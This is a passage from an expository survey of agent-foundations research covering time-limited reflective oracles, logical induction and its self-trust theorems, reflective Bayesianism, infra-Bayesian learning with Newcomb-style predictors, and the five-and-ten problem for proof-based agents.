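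A shared oracle therefore settles some of what one might have expected the players to settle by reasoning. It shows that mutual prediction is consistent, but using it assumes that the players have already coordinated on how to resolve every borderline case. It also only provides predictions, so it doesn't explain how an agent could trust a successor whose actions it can't predict.

### Oracles with a time limit

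Reflective oracles also require unlimited computation. Limit computability is little help to an agent with a deadline, because the approximation may be badly wrong for an unknown length of time. The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* proposes a version that an ordinary program could compute, because the oracle only has to be right about programs that finish quickly.

A simple time limit on each program does not restrict what programs can compute with the oracle's help. For any program $M$ that eventually halts, let $N$ be a program that, given a number $n$, runs $M$ for $n$ steps and reports the output if $M$ has halted. Otherwise, $N$ asks the oracle what $N$ would output if given $2^n$, and repeats the answer. Each call does little enough work, relative to the number it receives, to stay within the time limit, so the oracle has to be right about it. But starting from 10, the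 next numbers are 1,024 and $2^{1024}$, so a few calls are enough to find the output of a program that would take longer than the age of the universe to run.

The post solves this by forbidding a program from giving the programs it asks about a longer time limit than its own. The whole chain of queries then stays within the original limit. Only finitely many queries are short enough to fit, so finding the oracle's answers means finding an equilibrium among finitely many programs. If a program exceeds the limit, the oracle may answer anything.

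Even this restricted oracle is powerful. Programs can split up a long computation, with each one doing a few steps and passing the intermediate state to the next in a query. The time limit then restricts the computation's memory but not its total running time. The oracle can also solve any problem whose solutions are quick to check. For a program that guesses a solution at random and checks it, a single query can determine whether the probability of success is above a threshold smaller than the chance of any one guess.

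The proposal is preliminary. The theorems took about two hours to work out, and a commenter noted that the proof that such oracles exist did not seem rigorous, though he expected it to go through. The commenter also wanted an upper bound on the oracles' power, which the post does not give. If the construction works, it removes the need for an uncomputable device, but computing the answers could still take enormously long, since the number of possible queries grows exponentially with their permitted length. It also doesn't help the two drivers, whose game is tiny. A time-limited oracle could still send them both left, both right, or to either side at random.

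## Logical induction and beliefs about one's own beliefs

An agent without an oracle has to work with probabilities that a program can compute, and no such program can give probability 1 to every theorem of Peano Arithmetic and 0 to every sentence it refutes. Suppose one did. We could then use the quine trick to write a program $M$ that looks up the probability of "$M$ outputs 1", outputs 0 if that probability is above one half, and outputs 1 otherwise. $M$ always finishes, and Peano Arithmetic can prove the result of any finished computation. If $M$ outputs 1, the sentence is a theorem and has probability 1, so $M$ should have output 0. If $M$ outputs 0, Peano Arithmetic refutes the sentence and it has probability 0, so $M$ should have output 1.

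The self-referential probability function of Christiano and his co-authors avoids this contradiction only because no program can compute it. At any moment, a computable reasoner must be wrong about some consequences of its axioms, so it has to revise its beliefs by thinking as well as by observing.

### Conditioning on one proof at a time

The obvious way to do this is to start with a computable prior that obeys the laws for "and", "or" and "not", and condition it on each theorem as a prover finds it. Suppose the reasoner treats two sentences $A$ and $B$ as independent and gives each probability 1/2. A proof of "if $A$, then $B$" rules out the case where $A$ is true and $B$ is false, which had probability 1/4, so the probability of $A$ falls to 1/3. A proof of "if not $A$, then $C$" would have raised it instead.

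If Peano Arithmetic neither proves nor refutes $A$, and the prior rules out nothing consistent, a prover can push the reasoner's probability of $A$ below 1%, then above 99%, and back again without end. Applying the trick with $M$ to the reasoner's current probabilities given $A$ produces a theorem $B$ that, given $A$, the reasoner thinks at most 50% likely. Since $B$ is a theorem, "if $A$, then $B$" is one too, and conditioning on it at least halves the odds on $A$. Using "not $A$" in the same way gives a theorem that at least doubles the odds. The prover never publishes a falsehood and can still publish every theorem eventually.

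The argument assumes that the reasoner conditions only on the theorem and ignores the prover's reasons for choosing it. A more favorable order of proofs might do less damage, but the reasoner isn't guaranteed one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a related problem with Solomonoff's prior. If one conditions it on more axioms of Peano Arithmetic each day, the prior probability of the whole list must shrink to zero, so the conditional probabilities may not be well behaved.

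### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant, then at MIRI, and his co-authors treat the reasoner as a market. Each sentence has a share worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it must both buy and sell that share. A prover publishes a growing list of theorems, which on day $n$ might contain every theorem of Peano Arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

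A trader is a strategy for placing orders each day in response to the prices so far. It must be efficiently computable, meaning a program can write out the order for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. The size of each order must also vary continuously with the prices.

To value a trader's holdings, consider every way of calling sentences true or false that obeys the laws for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. Each of these is a plausible world $\mathbb{W}$. If $T_i$ stands for the trader's cash and shares from day $i$, its possible net worths are

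$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \Big\}.$$

The trader *exploits* the market if this set is bounded below but not above, so that the trader can gain without limit while risking only a fixed amount. A **logical inductor** is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the prover publishes the sentence, every share is worth \$1 in all plausible worlds, and the trader gains 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If it buys ten shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents each and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents each, it spends \$5. When the prover publishes "$\varphi$ or $\psi$", those shares are worth at least \$10, even if Peano Arithmetic never settles either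 sentence.

Bruno de Finetti and Frank Ramsey had defended the ordinary laws of probability with a similar argument, that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. But a bookmaker who knows one logical fact the reasoner doesn't can construct such bets, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. The logical induction criterion requires only that no bookmaker with an efficient strategy can win an unlimited amount from the reasoner.

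### What the traders enforce

If the price of a sentence kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20 cents per swing. If it never held more than one share, its risk would stay bounded while its gains grew without limit, so it would exploit the market. The price of every sentence in a logical inductor must therefore converge, unlike the probability of $A$ under conditioning. In the limit, the prices obey all the laws of probability and every theorem has probability 1. This doesn't contradict the argument about $M$, because no program can compute the limit.

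The more useful guarantee concerns patterns that the prover is slow to confirm. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but Peano Arithmetic can't prove this in general. It can prove each case by running the program, though the run for input $n$ may take far longer than $n$ days. For large enough $n$, a logical inductor gives case $n$ a probability close to 1 by day $n$, since otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying shares in these cases at too low a price. Similarly, if no efficient strategy can find a pattern in some very remote digits of π, the inductor learns to give each of them about a 10% chance of being a 7 until it can calculate the digit.

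Conditioning is harmless in this setting, because conditioning each day's prices on one more axiom turns a logical inductor for a weak theory into one for the stronger theory. The conditional probability of $\varphi$ given $\psi$ is the price of "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" divided by the price of $\psi$, and early on this ratio can exceed 100%. If the inductor priced "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" at 12 cents and $\psi$ at 1 cent, for example, the ratio would be 1,200%, so the definition caps it at 100%. Trading later corrects such mistakes, whereas the computable prior above could change only by conditioning.

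### How the algorithm sets its prices

Prices depend on what traders order, and orders depend on prices. To find a price at which this circle closes, the algorithm takes the trader's combined order for the day and looks for a fixed point of the rule

$$p(\varphi) \;\mapsto\; \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ p(\varphi) + T(p)[\varphi])\big),$$

where $T(p)[\varphi]$ is the number of shares of $\varphi$ that the trader buys at prices $p$, with sales counted as negative. The rule raises the price of anything the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of anything it wants to sell. Only finitely many sentences are in play each day, and orders vary continuously with prices, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point.

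Suppose a trader orders $0.6 - p$ shares of one sentence at price $p$. The fixed point is 0.6, where it buys nothing. If it instead orders $2 - p$ shares, its order is positive at every price, so the only fixed point is 1. It then buys one share for \$1, which can't make a profit. In general, the trader at a fixed point buys only at \$1 and sells only at \$0, so it gains nothing in any world.

The exact fixed point may include irrational prices, so the algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. These gains add up to at most \$1 in total.

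This handles one trader, but the criterion covers infinitely many. The algorithm lists every efficiently computable trader and has the first $n$ trading by day $n$. It makes a copy of each trader for each whole-dollar budget $b$, and scales down the copy's orders whenever they could lose more than $b$ in some plausible world. It then merges the copies into one trader, giving the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ the weight $2^{-k-b}$. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too, and the merged trader would make unlimited gains, because the other copies' weighted losses add up to at most a fixed amount. But the daily prices prevent the merged trader from gaining even \$1, so no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

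### What the inductor knows about its own probabilities

A logical inductor is a program, so arithmetic can express sentences about its prices, and the inductor must price those sentences too. The theorems about them concern sequences of sentences $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ that a program can write out efficiently. $P_n$ denotes the prices on day $n$.

The *introspection* theorem concerns sentences of the form "my probability for $\varphi_n$ is between $a_n$ and $b_n$". For any efficiently computable margins $\delta_n$ that shrink to zero, there are errors $\varepsilon_n$ that also shrink to zero, such that

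$$\text{if } a_n + \delta_n < P_n(\varphi_n) < b_n - \delta_n, \text{ then } P_n\big(\text{“}a_n < P_n(\varphi_n) < b_n\text{”}\big) > 1 - \varepsilon_n.$$

If $P_n(\varphi_n)$ is outside the interval by more than the margin, the inductor assigns a probability below $\varepsilon_n$ to its being inside. For example, if the price is 0.63 and the margin is 0.01, a mature inductor is nearly certain that the price is between 0.6 and 0.7. The theorem guarantees nothing about "between 0.63 and 0.7", because the price is too close to the edge. Christiano and his co-authors also gave up exact self-knowledge, but their reasoner was wrong by at most an infinitesimal amount and was certain of this from the start. An inductor has to learn about itself, and its errors are ordinary numbers that shrink over time.

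A second result replaces the interval with an estimate. The inductor's expected value for a quantity $X$ between 0 and 1 is

$$E_n(X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} P_n\big(\text{“}X > i/n\text{”}\big).$$

By the theorem on *expectations of probabilities*, the difference between $P_n(\varphi_n)$ and $E_n(\text{“}P_n(\varphi_n)\text{”})$ tends to zero, so the inductor's estimate of its own current probability becomes accurate. This result needs no margin, because the inductor can estimate its probability correctly even when it is unsure which side of a threshold that probability is on.

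### A sentence about ten o'clock tomorrow

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a very precise brain scanner who will check how confident you are in the sentence "At ten tomorrow, you will give this sentence a probability below 80%". If you are 75% confident at ten, the sentence is true and you should have been more confident, but if you are 85% confident, it is false and you should have been less confident. As the time approaches, each correction pushes you back towards 80%, until you can't tell whether the scanner will show a probability above or below it.

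For a logical inductor, the diagonal lemma provides one such sentence $\chi_n$ for each day $n$, equivalent to $P_n(\chi_n) < 0.8$. By the *paradox resistance* theorem, $P_n(\chi_n)$ tends to 0.8. A trader could profit by buying shares certain to pay \$1 if the price kept coming out at 75 cents, or by selling shares certain to pay nothing if it kept coming out at 85 cents. Because orders vary continuously with price, some price in between gives the traders as a whole no reason to move it.

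The price also can't stay just below 80 cents every day, because every sentence would then be true and buyers would gain 20 cents each time. Buying at about 80 cents gains 20 cents when the sentence is true and loses 80 cents when it is false. Gains and losses balance if the sentence is true four times out of five, since $0.8 \times 20 = 0.2 \times 80$. Garrabrant and colleagues prove something slightly weaker, that the proportion of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again. Anyone outside the market who computes the price precisely enough can see whether a given sentence is true, but no efficient trader can systematically profit from guessing beforehand.

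Each trader's strategy must be continuous in the price. If a trader could buy at any price below 80 cents and sell at any other price, there would be no price at which it stopped trading. The traders' slightly imprecise view of the price has the same effect as a reflective oracle's random answers. Caie's believer, by contrast, had no stable coherent credence because she knew her own credence exactly.

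### Trust in later beliefs

The price should be about 80 cents on the day before as well. Let $f(n)$ be a day after $n$, where $f$ is not too slow to compute. The *no expected net update* theorem states that the difference between $P_n(\varphi_n)$ and $E_n(\text{“}P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\text{”})$ tends to zero. A mature inductor may thus expect its probabilities to change, but it never gives a sentence a low probability while expecting to give it a high one tomorrow, or the reverse.

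The *self-trust* theorem is about learning what one's later belief will be. Roughly, it states that

$$E_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p,$$

where $\gtrsim$ means "at least, apart from an error that vanishes in the long run". If the inductor now thinks a conjecture unlikely, but supposes that it will later be more than 95% confident, then on that supposition it already gives the conjecture at least about 95%. It treats its later belief as good evidence. This is an approximate form of van Fraassen's principle of trust in one's future credences.

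Taken literally, the formula would be wrong for some sentences. Let $\varphi$ be "my later probability for this sentence will be below one half". If the later probability is one half or more, $\varphi$ is false, so trusting that probability would be a mistake. The exact theorem avoids this by replacing the yes-or-no condition "above $p$" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 just above $p$. The inductor gives $\varphi$ a very low probability conditional on its later probability being exactly one half, but a probability of about one half conditional only on its later probability being extremely close to one half.

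Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this self-trust, because the trust is probabilistic and doesn't require a proof. The inductor learns to trust Peano Arithmetic in a similar way. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the inductor becomes nearly certain by day $n$ that no proof of a contradiction has $f(n)$ or fewer symbols. But its probability that Peano Arithmetic is consistent in general never reaches 1, even in the limit, because the axioms neither prove nor disprove that claim. An agent that builds a successor would need comparable trust in beliefs other than its own.

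### Using Bayes and endorsing Bayes

These theorems cover much of what reflective consistency requires of beliefs, but an agent can also ask whether it is using the right method. In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski distinguishes simple belief in a method, which means reasoning by its rules, from reflective belief, which means accepting the further claims that would justify those rules. The two often differ. For example, set theory can't prove its own consistency, but the people who use it believe it is consistent. In these terms, a reasoner is reflectively consistent when its simple and reflective beliefs coincide.

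His main example is the earlier fair coin with different numbers. The Bayesian's two hypotheses are now that the coin lands heads one third of the time and that it does so two thirds of the time. If the Bayesian starts with even odds, then after $h$ heads and $t$ tails the odds are $2^{h-t}$ to 1 in favour of the second hypothesis. After 10,000 tosses, $h$ and $t$ typically differ by about 100, so the Bayesian is practically certain of one hypothesis, but will keep switching between the two forever as the tosses continue.

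The Bayesian's forecasts for heads are therefore usually close to one third or two thirds. Under the logarithmic score, they do roughly 85 bits worse per 1,000 tosses than a constant forecast of one half. The Bayesian would do better to return to an even posterior and stay there, since its two hypotheses average to one half. Adding "the coin is fair" to its list of hypotheses would be better still. Neither change is a Bayesian update, but Demski argues that a Bayesian that admits its posterior might never settle can reasonably prefer one of them.

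One objection is that the Bayesian's prior gives zero probability to the coin being fair, so by its own calculations ordinary updating looks best. Demski partly accepts this, agreeing that someone who has fully spelled out a probability distribution can't coherently keep it while regarding another fully spelled-out distribution as better. But people can trust a distribution without knowing what is in it. Someone who can't factor a large number may still prefer the probabilities that an accurate factoring program would produce, and can adopt them by running the program, which requires more computation but no new observation. The coin example works only if the agent can similarly judge its method from outside the two hypotheses, perhaps by checking its record of forecasts.

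An agent would need some further belief to endorse Bayesian updating unconditionally. It might believe that its prior is the best possible, or that nobody can learn anything without making observations. It might believe that its list contains the true hypothesis, or at least one that is best in the long run, but this assumption fails for the coin. It might also believe that it is calibrated, so that events it calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Calibration is the easiest of these to work towards. Someone who has forecast a one-third chance of a 1 throughout the sequence 010101… can see from the record that the forecast is too low, without noticing that the digits alternate. Even this correction may not be a Bayesian update, and good calibration can be computationally hard in general.

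Demski developed the alternative in an earlier essay, *Radical Probabilism*, whose title comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A radical probabilist still holds beliefs as probabilities but does not require every change of belief to come from conditioning on an observation. This leaves the question of which other changes are reasonable. Logical induction gives a partial answer, because an inductor revises its beliefs merely by computing for longer, and its traders can profit from revisions that are predictable in advance. They would also correct the coin-tosser's mistake. If half the digits in some sequence are 1s and no efficient strategy can predict which, a trader can profit from any price that keeps straying from 50 cents, so the inductor learns to forecast one half even if no one supplied that hypothesis.

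### What the theorems leave out

All these guarantees hold only eventually. One could replace an inductor's prices for the first billion days with nonsense, and the sequence would still satisfy the criterion. No program can compute in general how long to wait. Suppose one could give, for any theorem and any threshold below \$1, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that threshold. To test whether a sentence is a theorem, one could search for a proof while also checking whether the price is ever below a threshold after the day given for it. One of these searches would always succeed, because the price of a non-theorem converges to a value below \$1. One could therefore decide whether any sentence is a theorem, which is impossible.

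The algorithm is also extremely slow, since it simulates a growing list of traders and searches for prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues offer it as an ideal, like Solomonoff's method, and not for practical use. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues concede that the way the inductor updates is "not very transparent". The proofs show that its beliefs eventually become coherent, but not what a sensible single step of reasoning looks like. The inductor also can't direct its computation toward a particular question. Someone who wants its probability for Goldbach's conjecture has no obvious way to make it focus on the relevant sentences.

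For an agent that has to act, the most serious gap in logical induction concerns beliefs about things that don't happen. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly describe what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. After the proof, the inductor's probability that the theorem is false goes to zero, and the criterion no longer guarantees sensible beliefs about what would follow. The same problem affects actions an agent learns it will not take. A bet on "a good result, if I take this action" is called off when the agent does something else, so no trader can profit by correcting a bad estimate. The Troll Bridge puzzle shows how such an estimate can lead an agent to reject a good action. The theory of bounded inductive rationality is meant to prevent this by requiring the agent to test the claims it relies on.

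## Learning from hypotheses that describe only part of the world

A logical inductor only makes forecasts, but an agent that acts also needs some assurance about how well its policies will do in a world it can't fully describe. Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at MIRI, pointed out in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan that such an agent is too big to fit into its own hypotheses.

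Reflective oracles get round this by making the hypotheses powerful enough to include the agent. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, does the opposite and lets a hypothesis leave most of the world undescribed. Each hypothesis is a closed, convex set $C_i$ of probability distributions. The set contains every distribution with some property, and the agent gives no probabilities to the members of the set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The agent does give each set a prior weight $w_i$, and it chooses the policy $\pi$ that achieves

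$$\max_\pi \sum_i w_i \min_{\mu \in C_i} E_{\mu,\pi}[U],$$

where $U$ is its total payoff. In other words, it finds the lowest expected payoff that each hypothesis allows and averages these over the hypotheses. If every set has only one member, this is ordinary Bayesian choice.

### The even bits

Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0. Nine in ten odd-numbered bits are 1, but no learnable rule determines which. Before each bit, the agent may bet that it will be 0, winning \$1 if it is and losing \$20 if it isn't.

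An ordinary Bayesian starts with two hypotheses of equal prior weight. Under hypothesis A, even bits are always 0 and odd bits are fair coin tosses. Under hypothesis B, each even bit is 0 with probability 0.9 and each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.9. If the even bits are in fact always 0 and 90% of the odd bits are 1, A is exactly right about the even bits, but B predicts the odd bits so much better that the odds shift towards B by a factor of about 1.3 per pair on average. After 100 pairs, they favour B by more than 200 billion to one. The Bayesian is then offered bets that win \$1 if an even bit is 0 and lose \$20 if it is 1. It expects to lose \$1.10 on each (0.9 × \$1 − 0.1 × \$20), so it declines them all, although every even bit so far has been 0.

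Adding a third hypothesis that is right about both kinds of bit would solve this case. But every added hypothesis must also predict the odd bits, so some other pattern in them may mislead a Bayesian with the longer list. The normalized Solomonoff prior learns that the even bits are 0, but it is uncomputable. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, remarks that this shouldn't take a hard theorem, since people learn that hot stoves burn without a theory of everything else.

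An infra-Bayesian agent can use the set $C$ of all distributions under which every even-numbered bit is 0. Over 1,000 bits, betting that each even-numbered bit is 0 guarantees \$500. Any bet on an odd-numbered bit would lower the guarantee, because $C$ includes distributions under which that bet loses.

If this agent has B as a second hypothesis, it could decline the first 40 even bets and, if those 40 bits are all 0, bet on even bits until one is 1. If $C$ is right, this guarantees \$460. If B is right, the chance of 40 zeros in a row is about 1.5%, and the agent's expected loss is about 16 cents. A pattern in the odd bits wouldn't lead the agent to stop betting, because $C$ allows that pattern, and a policy that stopped on seeing it would have a low guarantee under $C$.

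An agent's *regret* under a hypothesis is how far it falls short of the best guarantee available under that hypothesis. A class of hypotheses is learnable if the agent's average regret can approach zero for every hypothesis in the class as its lifetime grows. Kosoy proved learnability for hypotheses with finitely many hidden states, provided the agent can always get from any state to any other. Without a condition like this, learning may be impossible. For example, if one of two levers leads to permanent ruin and the agent doesn't know which, it can't safely experiment. Infra-Bayesianism doesn't solve this problem.

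### Keeping to a plan

The agent also needs a way to update on what it sees without abandoning its policy. Updating each distribution in the set separately doesn't work, as an example from Appel and Kosoy shows. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and assigns no probabilities to them. The first gives a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. The second gives 0.5 whatever the agent says if the coin landed tails. If the coin landed heads, it gives 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

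Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is best. If the agent also plans to say "tails" when it lands heads, its expected payoffs in the two environments are 0.5 and 0.75, so it is guaranteed 0.5. If it plans to say "heads", they are 1 and 0.25, so it is guaranteed only 0.25. Always saying "tails" is therefore the best plan that doesn't randomize. But if the coin lands heads and the agent then considers only that case, either answer pays 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has any reason to prefer its plan.

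Appel and Kosoy solve this by attaching two numbers to each distribution. One is a scale factor for how probable the distribution made the events so far. The other is the expected payoff from the events that didn't happen, here 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. With these included, the agent makes the same comparison after the toss as before it. Unlike Bayes' rule, this update depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. In exchange, the agent still endorses its original plan after seeing the coin, which is an important part of reflective consistency.

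### A predictor as an adversary

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't model the predictor, because the predictor is modelling the agent. It can leave the prediction open, as it did with the odd bits, but this alone would lead it to take both boxes, since that guarantees \$1,000 and taking one box guarantees nothing. Appel and Kosoy therefore add the "Nirvana trick", a rule that the agent gets unlimited reward if it ever contradicts the prediction.

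| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | \$1,000,000 | unlimited |
| Agent takes both | unlimited | \$1,000 |

The worst result is now \$1,000,000 for taking one box and \$1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one. Its experience never contradicts the rule, because the predictor in this problem is always right.

Giving unlimited reward for an impossible event looks like a hack, and Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel had found a more natural way to express it. A hypothesis can assign an empty set of distributions to a contradiction, and the minimum over an empty set is, by convention, infinite. The version with unlimited reward also requires the agent not to randomize. An agent that tossed a coin would have some chance of contradicting any prediction, so its expected reward would always be unlimited. Appel and Kosoy instead treat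 the coin as part of the environment. This suits an embedded agent, whose source of randomness may be biased or readable by others.

If the agent plays repeatedly and its prior includes the right hypothesis, it learns to do as well as the best policy chosen in advance, without being given a causal diagram of the problem. This also works when the predictor's reward depends on what the agent would have done if a coin had landed the other way. A Bayesian who chose policies in advance could also do well in these problems, but would need a hypothesis that describes the predictor.

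The method fails in one version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts the million in one box only if it expects the agent, on seeing the million, to leave the other box alone. Even if the agent would do so, the predictor can wrongly expect it to take both, and so leave the first box empty. The agent then never sees the million and never contradicts the prediction, so the worst case is \$1,000 whatever it would have done. The method works if the prediction concerns what the agent does on seeing an *empty* box. An agent that would then take only the empty box can't find it empty, because its choice would contradict the prediction.

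In general, the basic theory can't handle environments that punish an agent for what it would do in a situation with probability zero. Adding a little noise removes the problem. If the million sometimes appears regardless of the prediction, a wrong prediction has some chance of being contradicted, so the worst case no longer includes a wrong prediction. Kosoy calls both this fix and another that uses infinitesimal probabilities "a little hacky".

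### Is the worst case too cautious?

One reader of the 2020 sequence objected that in the worst case they would have a stroke within seconds, and that nobody chooses policies for that case. The reply is that the agent considers the worst case only within each hypothesis. Another hypothesis can put a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds. A hypothesis under which the agent is doomed whatever it does does not affect its choice, because it lowers the value of every policy equally.

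This answers the objection only if the agent has suitable hypotheses. Suppose its only hypothesis about the even bits is that each has at most a 10% chance of being 1. This hypothesis is true, but the worst case it allows is a loss of \$1.10 per bet, so the agent would turn down the \$500 and have no regret by its own standard.

Matolcsi points out a stranger problem, that a policy with low regret can still do something foolish when events go better than any of its hypotheses guarantee, because an adversary would never have allowed those events. In his story, an agent that knows hot stoves burn touches one anyway, because its day has gone so unexpectedly well that it has no plan for the situation.

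A roughly correct hypothesis can prevent this. To put numbers on another of his examples, suppose each 1 in a sequence costs the agent \$10, and the agent can also waste \$1 per round on a pointless action. The 1s appear at the positions not divisible by any square above 1, which are about 61% of all positions. The agent doesn't know this rule, but one of its hypotheses is that every bit at a multiple of 4 or 9 is 0. Under that hypothesis, an adversary could put 1s at two thirds of the positions. If the agent's policy were to waste \$1 per round on seeing the true pattern, the adversary would do better to show that pattern. The agent would lose about 59 cents less per round to 1s but \$1 more to waste. The policy would therefore have a regret of about 41 cents per round, so an agent with low regret can't follow it.

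Nobody knows which hypotheses would be enough for the real world. One proposal is to include hypotheses that limit the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove. Matolcsi replies that an average over any fixed period fails if good and bad spells keep getting longer, and that an agent can't test a lifetime average until much of its life is over. He calls the guarantees proved so far "pretty weak", though better than the Bayesian ones.

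Proponents answer that a Bayesian with limited computing power has to assume more, namely that the whole world is simple and easy to compute. This assumption is false of any world that contains the Bayesian. An infra-Bayesian needs to assume only that the world has some regularities that are simple and easy to compute. This is a good argument for partial hypotheses, but it doesn't settle which ones an agent should have.

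### Hypotheses from no agent's point of view

The theory so far is still dualistic, because its hypotheses describe which observations follow which actions. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a forum post from April 2025, illustrates a problem this causes with the hypothesis that a fundamental constant of physics will double if every pixel in the agent's camera turns the same colour. An agent with Solomonoff's prior gives this hypothesis too much probability, because the pixels are its input and a short program can refer to them. A description that starts from the laws of physics needs a great deal of information to pick out those pixels.

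In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel propose hypotheses about the physical state of the universe and the results of computations. These hypotheses don't start from any agent's observations. An operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the universe runs. An agent can locate itself by finding where the universe runs the agent's code.

For example, if someone works out 7 × 9 on a calculator, the history of the universe is compatible only with the answer 63, so the universe has run that computation. If nothing in the universe depends on the product, the universe's history is compatible with any answer, even 16, and the universe has not run the computation. Under any hypothesis, the full result of a computation that the universe never runs is uncertain. The agent's goals are about which computations run, so two agents with different sensors can have the same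 goal.

Whenever the original bridge transform allowed some set of computations to be running, it also allowed any larger set, up to all of them, so no hypothesis could rule out that a given program was running. This is the monotonicity principle, and it is a serious flaw because it conflicts with ordinary human preferences. An agent could have a reason to make a good computation run, but never to prevent one that amounts to someone suffering, because in the worst case that computation runs whatever the agent does.

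The 2025 post replaces this with a "conservative" bridge transform, which starts from the possibilities in which as few computations run as the agent's beliefs allow. Hypotheses can now specify that a program isn't running. But making the agent's beliefs more specific can now add possibilities to the result, which it shouldn't do and didn't do under the old transform. If the agent knows nothing about how a computation is related to physics, the new transform treats them as unrelated. If the agent then becomes certain of the computation's answer, the transform implies that the universe runs it, which it had previously ruled out. Because the agent's ignorance leads to a confident conclusion, the transform may need further revision. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap. No regret bounds exist yet for physicalist agents, and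 even the planned guarantees would need assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory.

### Agents that learn about their own computations

Kosoy's work on metacognitive agents applies partial hypotheses to mathematics. The agent can run any program on a computer, which it treats as part of its environment. Its hypotheses describe how programs' results relate to each other and to the outside world, but needn't determine every result. The agent can therefore be uncertain about mathematics and decide which computations are worth running. Kosoy aims for regret bounds between a standard that ignores mathematical knowledge, which would be too weak, and one that assumes logical omniscience, which would require something like AIXI.

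Some of these programs can express hypotheses, so the agent can consider the hypothesis that what such a program's output describes is true. This hypothesis is recursive because it concerns the results of programs, including the program that expresses it. Kakutani's theorem again provides fixed points. In Kosoy's construction they form a closed, convex set, which is a legitimate hypothesis, so the agent doesn't have to pick one fixed point as a reflective oracle does. An agent that learned such a hypothesis could then use the program's output to guide its learning, which would be a simple form of self-improvement. Kosoy has described this construction only in outline, and hasn't shown that any practical algorithm can learn this way.

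## Proof-based agents that know their own source code

Kosoy's metacognitive agents learn about programs by running them. MIRI's researchers had earlier studied an agent that instead reads its own source code and tries to prove what each action would lead to, but such an agent can get even a trivial choice wrong.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write this as two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code by the quine trick. The universe, $U$, pays out whatever the agent takes:

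```
U:
  if A() = 10, return 10
  if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent, $A$, looks for proofs about its two actions, where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10:

```
A:
  spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
    "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
  if the search finds one with x > y, return 5
  otherwise, return 10
```

If an agent that used conditional probabilities became certain that it would take the \$5, the probability of getting \$10 given that it takes the \$10 would be 0/0, which is undefined.

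The proof-based agent has a problem similar to division by zero. In logic, "if $X$, then $Y$" counts as true whenever $X$ is false. So if the agent takes the \$5, both "if it takes the \$10, it gets nothing" and "if it takes the \$10, it gets a million dollars" are true.

Löb's theorem can be used to show that this oddity leads the agent to make the wrong choice. Let $P$ be the sentence "if $A() = 5$ then $U() = 5$, and if $A() = 10$ then $U() = 0$".

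1. Suppose $P$ has a proof that the agent's search will find.
2. In $P$, $x$ is 5 and $y$ is 0, so the agent returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5, which makes the first half of $P$ true.
4. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
5. Therefore, if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 only trace what two short programs do, so Peano Arithmetic can prove their conclusion, $\Box P \to P$. By Löb's theorem, it also proves $P$.
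7. The agent finds the proof of $P$ and takes the \$5.

Since the search is finite, the argument strictly needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and it works only if the search is long enough. An agent with too short a search would find no proof and take the \$10 by default.

The proof of $P$ is a spurious proof. It contains no mistake, and $P$ is true, but the half of $P$ about the \$10 is true only because the agent doesn't take the \$10. More thought would not help the agent, because there is no error to find, and neither would experience, because the agent never takes the \$10 and sees what happens.

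Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" with this agent, since finding a proof can only make it take the \$5. They also consider an agent that acts on the first proof it finds about both actions, whichever action that proof favours. If it looks at short proofs first, it takes the \$10, because the genuine proof is very short. But if we replace the universe with a program that behaves identically and is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer. Spurious proofs hardly lengthen, so the agent finds one of them first.

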